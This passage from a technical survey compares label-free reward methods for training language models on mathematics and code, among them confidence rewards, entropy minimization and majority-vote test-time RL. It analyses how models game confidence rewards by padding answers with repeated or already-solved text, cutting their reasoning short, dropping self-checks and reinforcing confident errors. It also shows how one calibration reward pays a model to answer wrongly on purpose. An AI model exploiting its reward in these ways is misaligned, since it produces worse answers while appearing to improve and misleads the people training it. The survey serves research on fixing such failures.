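Surprisingly, training with Intuitor only on mathematics also improved the model's code scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reward based on every token encourages better general reasoning, whereas a correct-answer reward depends only on the end result. The model trained with Intuitor tended to explain its approach before writing a program. The one trained with GRPO usually started with the code, and in one published example it returned the empty template from the prompt. Training with Intuitor on programming problems instead of mathematics gave almost the same code scores, 15.3% on LiveCodeBench and 41.1% on CRUXEval. Programming practice therefore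 seems to contribute little to the gain, some of which may come from better instruction-following rather than better reasoning.

The code gain is also sensitive to the KL penalty. With no penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as GRPO. It scored 9.0% with $\beta = 0.0001$ and 13.0% with $\beta = 0.01$. The value in the main comparison, 0.005, was the best of the four on both code tests. GRPO used the same settings as Intuitor, without separate tuning.

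The original recipe failed with larger models, so Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| | GRPO | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | Intuitor | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
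| | GRPO | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | Intuitor | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

Intuitor now matched or beat GRPO on mathematics, but its large lead on LiveCodeBench disappeared. On OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, the two methods' scores differed by no more than half a point on all four tests. In short runs on several models, Intuitor can therefore perform nearly as well as training with correct answers, but there is no consistent evidence that it generalizes better to code.

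### RENT and EM-RL

Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, RENT (Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization), rewards a model for low token-level entropy. They used GRPO to train six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, sampling five responses per question. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. Those tests show how well a model can adapt to a particular set of questions, but not whether the improvement carries over to new ones.

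They also ran Intuitor and majority voting on one of the models, along with a simple control that rewarded responses only for putting the answer in the required format. AMC, like AIME, is an American high-school mathematics competition:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format reward | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
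| Majority voting | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Intuitor | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

RENT had the best average, but voting would be slightly ahead without AIME, which has only 30 problems. GSM8K, the one test with separate training questions, gives little evidence of generalization. RENT improved five of the six models there by 0.2 to 1.1 points, although some had little room to improve. The sixth, Mistral-7B, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%.

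Agarwal and colleagues tested both token-level and trajectory-level entropy in a method called EM-RL. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 programming prompts, with four responses to each and the original rewards that are not divided by length. They compared EM-RL with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Another alternative rewarded each response by the share of the group that gave the same answer. The averages cover five mathematics tests and two programming tests:

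| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO, labelled data | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO, labelled data | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Agreement with the group | 40.7 | Not applicable |
| EM-RL, token-level | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| EM-RL, trajectory-level | 41.6 | 26.4 |

Token-level EM-RL slightly beat GRPO on both averages and came close to RLOO. But Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each run, which would normally require known answers. The stopping point matters because confidence rewards often stop helping after a while.

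A simpler method, EM-FT, needs no comparison between responses. It samples one response per prompt and adjusts the weights directly to lower the entropy of the model's token distributions. EM-FT reached 40.2% on mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but only 22.8% on programming.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from just one unlabelled example and about ten updates. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data, to ensure it had not seen the test questions before.

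The results are less consistent outside the Qwen family. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, token-level EM-RL raised the average score on the five mathematics tests only from 19.6% to 19.9%, while RLOO reached 25.6%. RENT raised the same model's score from 49.6% to 54.8% on MATH500 and from 22.1% to 33.9% on AMC. The two experiments differed in several ways, including whether the reward was a sum or an average. Since RENT trained on the test questions, its gains do not show that entropy rewards would help this model on new problems.

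### Why confidence might track correctness

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, and that pretraining already makes models capable enough at mathematics and code. They suggest that Llama improved less because it started with weaker mathematical reasoning, which made its confidence less reliable.

Zhao and colleagues note that models are less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems. They suggest that a model can become more confident by writing out its reasoning in more detail, which may also make the answer more reliable. Qwen2.5-3B did write longer responses after training with Intuitor than with GRPO. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, so lower confidence on difficult problems does not by itself help it.

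Kang and colleagues tested this more directly by sampling up to 64 answers to each question and selecting the one with the highest self-certainty. This worked better as the number of samples increased, and with many samples self-certainty outperformed the other measures they tried. On mathematics problems with clear final answers, however, choosing the most confident answer was less accurate than choosing the most common one. Their best results on such problems came from a vote that gave more weight to confident answers.

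Averaging self-certainty over a whole response can reveal a mistake in a single step because the mistake can also lower self-certainty in later steps. In one example, the model made an error in its first step toward solving a quadratic equation. The later calculations followed correctly from that error, but self-certainty remained lower than in a correct solution. A measure based only on the probabilities of the chosen tokens gave the later steps similar scores in both solutions.

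Prabhudesai and colleagues found that, before training, confidence correlated with accuracy much more strongly in the last part of a response than in the first. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone correlated only weakly with accuracy, perhaps because copying out an answer is easy once the reasoning has settled on it, whether or not it is right. They also show accuracy and confidence rising together during training. This is weaker evidence that confidence tracks correctness, since both could rise even if confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones on the same question.

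Training can also change how confidence relates to correctness. Zhao and colleagues found that correct answers on MATH500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones after training with either GRPO or Intuitor, and the gap was clearest after Intuitor. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite at the few tokens where the model's decisions strongly affect the result. During training with correct-answer rewards, entropy at these tokens fell further in wrong responses than in right ones, so the model ended up more confident when it was wrong. Both findings can hold because an average over a whole response can hide what happens at a few tokens.

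For some tasks, there is little reason to expect confidence to help. Agarwal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct statements about a person's values and asked it to predict whether that person would agree with a new one. Its accuracy was 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after three kinds of entropy minimization. They suggest that the model relied on broad assumptions about people's values from pretraining, and that greater confidence in those assumptions did not help it predict a particular person's views.

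## How confidence rewards go wrong

A confidence reward rises whenever the model's next-token predictions become more certain, even if its answers don't improve. The model can raise the reward by writing less, repeating itself, adding text that is easy to predict, or no longer reconsidering its steps. Which of these happens depends on how the reward combines confidence across tokens and on how the model wrote before training.

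### Very short answers and endless repetition

He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, using about 17,000 math problems. They tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Responses filled up with repeated text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Responses filled up with repeated text |
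| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass through the data |
| Majority voting | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass through the data |

Sequence probability falls with almost every extra token, so a short guess can earn more than a careful solution. Compare a 10-token guess whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 with a 100-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9:

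$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006 \qquad\qquad 0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$$

The model is less sure of every token in the guess, yet the guess earns about 200 times the reward.

The entropy rewards are averages, so predictable tokens improve them. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, and the model appends 400 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.01. The new average is

$$\frac{100\times 0.5+400\times 0.01}{500}\approx 0.11$$

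The solution is the same as before, but its measured entropy is almost 80% lower. Repetition is an easy way to lower entropy, because a sentence that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B with the logarithm of sequence probability, response length and accuracy dropped quickly. When they divided this reward by response length and used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses grew too long and training became unstable. Rewarding low token-level entropy did the most damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, it produced the same character whatever the prompt.

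A model can also raise its average confidence by producing fewer uncertain tokens. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, using programming problems and no KL penalty. They tested self-certainty, both kinds of entropy and the top-two gap as rewards, all averaged over the response. By step 100, all four had cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. GRPO with software tests as the reward kept it at about 5,300.

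The same arithmetic can explain both padding and shortening. If a response has 6,000 tokens of exploratory reasoning with an average entropy of 0.6 and a 1,000-token solution with an average of 0.2, its overall average is 0.54. Deleting the reasoning lowers the average to 0.2. A base model that writes short solutions has less reasoning to delete, which may be why He and colleagues saw padding instead.

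The slow decline of self-certainty also did not carry over to code, where it declined the most in Jin and colleagues' experiment, to 9.3% on LiveCodeBench by step 200. Token-level entropy peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100, but then declined too.

### Intuitor with a frozen scorer

Intuitor normally uses the current policy to measure self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring with a frozen copy of the base model instead. Around step 100, the policy began to append another, already solved problem to its answers. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. This is a more elaborate form of padding, since the text of an easy solved problem raises the average confidence of the whole response.

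Training stayed stable when the scorer was the current policy, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. It is not obvious why it would, since a policy that often appends solved problems also gets better at predicting them, which could raise its confidence in the padding.

Something similar happened in their experiments even with an updated scorer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training with Intuitor made this more common. Training became stable after they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 responses per problem.

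Updating the scorer may block one exploit, but later evidence shows that confidence can still rise while accuracy falls. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran Intuitor with an updated scorer on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero in a run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The drop was smaller in another of their comparisons, from 69.7% to 62.7%.

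### "No Free Lunch": early gains, then decline

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained several models with self-certainty and both kinds of entropy. Their setup was close to Intuitor's, but with eight responses per problem instead of seven. These are the MATH500 scores for self-certainty, in percent:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
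| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that models typically improve for about 20 steps and then decline. The first two models fit this pattern well. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, kept improving. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its stronger knowledge let it reason well with less hesitation. Their result for Qwen2.5-3B conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that Intuitor held steady near its peak on the same model for two passes through the data.

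Training Qwen2.5-3B with either entropy reward collapsed by step 40. But after 80 steps of training with token-level entropy, Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.2% on MATH500 and Qwen3-4B scored 78.8%, both far above their starting scores.

The same training did not produce lasting gains on harder problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B rose from 50.0% to 61.5% after 20 steps, then fell to 30.8% by step 80. The length limits may be part of the reason. Responses could have up to 3,072 tokens on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME, so shorter reasoning could help a model finish within the limit on MATH500 but remove useful reasoning on AIME. AIME also has few problems, so its scores are noisy.

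Much of the early improvement came from formatting. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B initially gave 291 correct answers, but only 260 of them were in the required format. After 20 steps it gave 289 correct answers, 288 of them in the required format, so its score rose even though it solved no more problems. By step 40 it gave only 261 correct answers, all in the required format.

Zhang and colleagues also counted 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps". With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B's responses over 80 training steps, and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B's over 40. The words tend to occur where a model could continue or reconsider, so its next-token distribution is spread out. A confidence reward favours responses with fewer such points, including points where the model would have caught a mistake.

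In one example, Qwen3-1.7B was asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, which is −13x + 3, before and during training with token-level entropy. The untrained model found the answer after about 2,800 tokens, then kept generating text about whether to write it differently until it ran out of space. At step 40, the model solved the problem and stopped. At step 80, it simplified 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to −5x, did not check the sum, and gave the wrong answer. Training reduced unnecessary deliberation at first, but further training removed checking that the model needed.

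### Why tuned models gained less

All three rewards lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score within 20 steps. Instruction tuning had already trained the model to present its answers properly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's low initial entropy, which left little useful uncertainty to remove.

To test this, they blended a base model with its instruction-tuned version by taking a weighted average of their weights:

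$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}+(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each blend with self-certainty:

| Share of tuned weights, $r$ | Initial entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

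Higher entropy came with larger gains, but this does not show that entropy caused them. Adding tuned weights probably also improved the model's formatting, so less of the easy early gain remained.

Some instruction-tuned models do improve with confidence rewards. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 68.8% to 72.3% on GSM8K. Most of RENT's gains in the previous section also came from tuned models, although RENT trained them largely on the test questions.

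### How a confident error gets reinforced

If the most confident response in a GRPO group is wrong, a confidence reward makes the error more likely.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, rewarding low trajectory-level entropy for 100 rounds. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. On the other three, the top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The result depended mainly on whether the most confident response in each group was usually correct.

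Lu and colleagues built a small mathematical example in which the same reward first helps and then hurts. A model chooses among three answers. The likeliest is wrong and has a confidence score of 0, the correct one has a score of 1, and a rare wrong one has a score of 2. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\theta d}$, where $d$ is its score and $\theta$ grows as training continues, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For some values of $\theta$, the probabilities in percent are:

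| $\theta$ | Wrong, score 0 | Correct, score 1 | Wrong, score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 57.5 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| 2.19 | 24.2 | 51.5 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 95.5 |

The correct answer first gains probability from the less confident error, then loses it to the more confident one. The example has no KL penalty and is far simpler than a real model, so it shows only that this reversal is possible. It also shows how an error that is at first too rare to affect accuracy can eventually become the dominant answer.

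Lu and colleagues gave two versions of an Intuitor-trained model a longer problem that included finding the proper divisors of 284. The version from training step 20 listed them correctly. The version from step 115 calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off its list and repeatedly confirmed the incomplete list. This response had a self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the correct one.

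### Damage to calibration

An overconfident model becomes worse calibrated if its confidence rises while its accuracy stays the same or falls. Jin and colleagues found that training on self-certainty raised confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, which made confidence less useful for telling them apart. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on mathematics, so the effect may depend on the task and the length of training.

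Rewards for correct answers can also cause overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using known answers to compute the reward. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To measure overconfidence, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only groups where confidence exceeded accuracy. The average gap rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

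A correctness reward causes overconfidence because it gives no credit for appropriate doubt. A model that puts 60% of its probability on correct responses to a question has an expected reward of 0.6, and it can raise this to 1 by putting all its probability on one correct response. Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty carries over to similar questions where the favoured answer is wrong. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) also reports that confident errors build up during training on correctness and make the model's responses less varied, and it proposes a larger penalty for them.

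GRPO's division by the standard deviation can add to the problem. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the chance of an uncertain event, rewarding them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time and the model predicts 0.7. Raising the prediction slightly increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.7 when the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 1/0.3 when it does not. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two effects cancel:

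$$0.7\times\frac{1}{0.7}-0.3\times\frac{1}{0.3}=0$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two effects equally strong on each occasion. The balance becomes 0.7 − 0.3, which is positive, so training pushes the prediction toward certainty. On synthetic data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it, though accuracy was 75% in both cases.

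A rise in confidence alone does not show that a confidence reward has done damage, because training on correctness can also raise confidence. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, self-certainty rose from 23.8 to 24.5 after GRPO with software tests, and to between 30.6 and 36.2 after training on the four confidence rewards. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a correctness reward lowers the probability of a confident error, while a confidence reward can raise it.

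Several fixes for overconfidence require known correct answers. Ma and colleagues have the model state its confidence after its answer, and they reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, this reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some rewards for good calibration can also encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. One common rule gives a model with stated confidence $c$ a reward of $-(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right that honestly states 0.6 has an expected reward of −0.24. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero, it gets almost 0. Adding one point for a correct answer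 fixes this by raising the honest model's expected reward to 0.36, while the deliberate wrong answer still gets almost 0.

### Selective Internal Feedback

Lu and colleagues designed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) to make self-certainty a safer reward without using known answers. They had noticed that averaging self-certainty over a response can hide differences between its tokens. Rewarding only the most confident tenth of the tokens produced fast early gains and then a sharp decline, while rewarding only the least confident tenth preserved more of the improvement.

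SIF therefore compares responses at several levels of confidence:

1. Sample eight responses to a problem and set aside any shorter than 550 tokens.
2. Sort the tokens in each remaining response from most to least confident.
3. Average self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread across the sorted list.
4. Count one response as beating another if its average is higher in at least eight windows.
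5. Give a reward of 1 to responses that beat at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
6. Skip the problem if every remaining response has the same reward. Otherwise, update the policy with GRPO.

If all eight responses are long enough, a response has to beat six of the other seven to earn a reward. It can no longer earn one with just a few extremely confident passages or a small lead in the overall average.

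Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and tested them on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent. For SIF it uses the final model, while for the other methods it uses the version with the best validation score:

| Model | Before | Intuitor | Majority voting | SIF | GRPO, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 27.07 | 26.17 | 27.55 |
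| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 35.56 | 39.19 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 43.72 | 45.29 | 43.81 |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models even though Intuitor had the advantage of a chosen stopping point. On the two Qwen models, it also beat GRPO with correct answers.

Simpler changes to Intuitor did not prevent collapse. Rewarding the two responses with the highest average self-certainty raised Qwen3-1.7B to 75.89% on MATH, but its final score was 6.14%. Discarding 40% of responses at random led to a final score of 15.14%. In a separate comparison, SIF peaked at 73.4% and finished at 72.7%, while a filter that only excluded responses shorter than 550 tokens peaked at 69.2% and finished at 65.2%.

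Comparing ten windows may not be the main reason SIF works. In an experiment on five benchmarks, replacing the windows with a plain average and dropping the length rule lowered the final score only from 47.24% to 46.75%. Removing the requirement that a response beat three quarters of the others lowered it to 45.44%. Intuitor scored 42.70%.

SIF can still reward an error if the model is confident throughout the response. It lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1% to 83.6%, and it did worse than majority voting on Llama. The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted only 115 steps. In experiments by He and colleagues, the most stable training on self-generated rewards lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing, so the SIF runs are too short to show whether SIF prevents collapse or only delays it. Lu and colleagues do not guarantee stability.

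## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

Unlike a confidence reward, a majority-vote reward depends only on final answers, so padding and repetition don't raise it by themselves. But a wrong answer still earns the reward if the model gives it often enough.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the very questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers:

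1. Sample 64 responses to a question from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
4. Keep 32 of the responses. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. Update the weights with GRPO, then repeat with the new policy, which casts new votes.

The main experiments trained each model separately on each benchmark, with 10 passes through MATH500, 30 through AMC and 80 through the 30 problems of AIME. Accuracy in percent before and after training was as follows:

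| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
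| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

TTRL produces large gains on mathematics but small ones on GPQA's science questions. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well with TTRL as with reinforcement learning on the correct answers to the same test questions. After training on one benchmark, it also improved on the others, so it had not merely adapted to the questions it was trained on.

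Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, however. *No Free Lunch* measured Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 53.2% on MATH500 before training, far above the 32.7% that Zuo and colleagues reported. When they trained this model on each of MATH500's five difficulty levels separately, its average response shrank from about 2,000 tokens to between 600 and 1,000. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the 40-point gain may come from finishing within the limit and presenting the answer properly. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% at the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% at the hardest, which suggests the method needs a model that already knows a good deal about the task.

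A model trained on labels from its own majority votes can become more accurate than its initial majority vote. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above that of its initial vote. The labels can improve during training because the model votes again after every update, and what it learns on one problem can change its vote on another.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They ran TTRL on five small instruction-tuned models and scored the final version of each, rather than choosing the best stopping point. All five improved on MATH500. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 72.4% to 76.1%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, and training collapsed on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

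### What happens when the pseudo-label is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. Of eight rollouts, four answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9. The pseudo-label is 12, so four rollouts earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The last column shows the advantages that the correct label would have given:

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the correct label |
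|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −1 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.77 |

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of −1, so the update makes the correct answer less likely and the mistake more likely. Only the rollout that answered 9 received the right reward.

The share of correct rewards can be much higher when the wrong answers are scattered. A wrong rollout should earn 0, and it does earn 0 as long as its answer differs from the wrong pseudo-label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If the pseudo-label is wrong, the only rollouts with the wrong reward are those that match it and those that are correct:

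$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1-\text{share matching the pseudo-label}-\text{share correct}$$

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 92% of its rewards were correct even though only 37% of its pseudo-labels were. The most frequent answer made up 16.6% of the base model's predictions, so when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and correctly went unrewarded. A weak model can therefore have more accurate rewards than a stronger one that keeps making the same mistake. This may also help explain the small gains on GPQA, where each question offers only a few wrong answers to choose from.

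Reward accuracy makes the training signal look better than it is, though. Suppose two of eight rollouts answer 12, one gives the correct 15, and the other five give five different wrong answers. Five of the eight rewards are then correct. But the two rollouts that answered 12 each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the update encourages a wrong answer and discourages the correct one along with the five other wrong ones. Lucky hits limit the damage on such a question, but they don't teach the model the right answer. The model has to learn right answers from questions where the vote is right, or through improvement that carries over from those questions.

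### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A pseudo-label can be wrong for two reasons. The first, which Wang and colleagues call "population-majority bias", is that the model favours a wrong answer, which would win the vote even with unlimited rollouts. The second, "finite-rollout variation", is that the model favours the right answer but another answer happens to win among the few rollouts sampled.

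They separate the two exactly for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the chance that one rollout is correct, and let $V$ be the chance that the vote among $m$ rollouts differs from the answer the model favours. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

$$U=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } \rho>\tfrac12\\[2pt] 1-V & \text{if } \rho<\tfrac12\end{cases}\qquad\text{where}\qquad V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

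More votes make $V$ smaller. They also push the probability that the majority answer is wrong toward zero if the model's most likely answer is right, and toward one if it is wrong.

At 60% accuracy per rollout, a vote among three is wrong if none or only one of them is correct:

$$0.4^3+3\times0.6\times0.4^2=0.352$$

With five votes, at most two must be correct:

$$0.4^5+5\times0.6\times0.4^4+10\times0.6^2\times0.4^3=0.317$$

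At 40% accuracy, the same sums give the chance that the vote is right. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is therefore:

| Accuracy per rollout | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 65 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 5% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 95% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, because it only has to be more common than any single wrong answer. This is how a model with 12.9% accuracy on AIME could produce correct pseudo-labels for 37% of the problems.

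Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC. Using more rollouts made both the pseudo-labels and the improvement steadier. But the size of the majority doesn't show whether its answer is correct, because a model can be nearly unanimous about a wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, its rollouts came to agree almost completely, but hardly any of its pseudo-labels were correct.

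Their own method, PC-Dr.DPO, therefore addresses only unlucky samples. It pairs responses that match the pseudo-label with responses that do not, trains on the pairs with a form of DPO, and updates more cautiously when the winning answer's share of the votes is small. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, although every method collapsed in two of those 24. On MATH500 it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 73.3%, compared with 70.9% for TTRL.

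### Why more votes from one model do not help enough

The model samples each rollout independently but from the same policy, so a false rule it has learned is likely to affect all of them.

Average accuracy can hide the effect. Suppose a model answers ten two-choice questions. On six of them, 90% of its rollouts are correct, and on the other four only 15% are, so its average accuracy is 60%. If its accuracy were 60% on every question, a majority vote among 65 rollouts would be wrong about 5% of the time. Here, a large vote is almost always right on the six questions and almost always wrong on the four, so about 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and adding rollouts doesn't fix this.

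Polling several models can help if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right on 80% of two-choice questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10% of the questions. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 20%, the same as one model.

Real models share some of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of leaderboard questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since multiple-choice questions have few wrong options. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Adding a second model can therefore remove mistakes that only the first one makes, but it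 helps less with mistakes that strong models share, and a voting reward would reinforce those shared mistakes in all the models.

How the votes are weighted also matters. RLCCF, a method in the survey by He and colleagues, samples several answers from each model and gives more weight to models whose answers are more consistent. It multiplies each model's votes by the number of times that model gave its most common answer. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of eight, while two others each give the right answer five times out of eight and scatter their remaining votes. A plain count favours the right answer by 10 votes to 8, but the weighted count favours the wrong answer by 64 (8 × 8) to 50 (2 × 5 × 5). Weighting by self-consistency helps only if the more consistent model is also the more accurate one.

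### Asking the question in different words

Some mistakes depend on how a question is worded. A model may misread one phrasing of a word problem and understand another, so agreement across phrasings is somewhat better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement within a single phrasing.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the policy answer the original question and a rephrased version eight times each. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. In the example above, if most rollouts on the rephrased question ended in 15, the three correct rollouts on the original would each get an advantage of +1.29 instead of −1.

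Their comparison also shows how much of the benefit comes simply from having more questions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH, in percent:

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, original questions only | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Voting, original and rephrased questions | 80.2 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 15.6 |
| Each phrasing labels the other | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
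| Known answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

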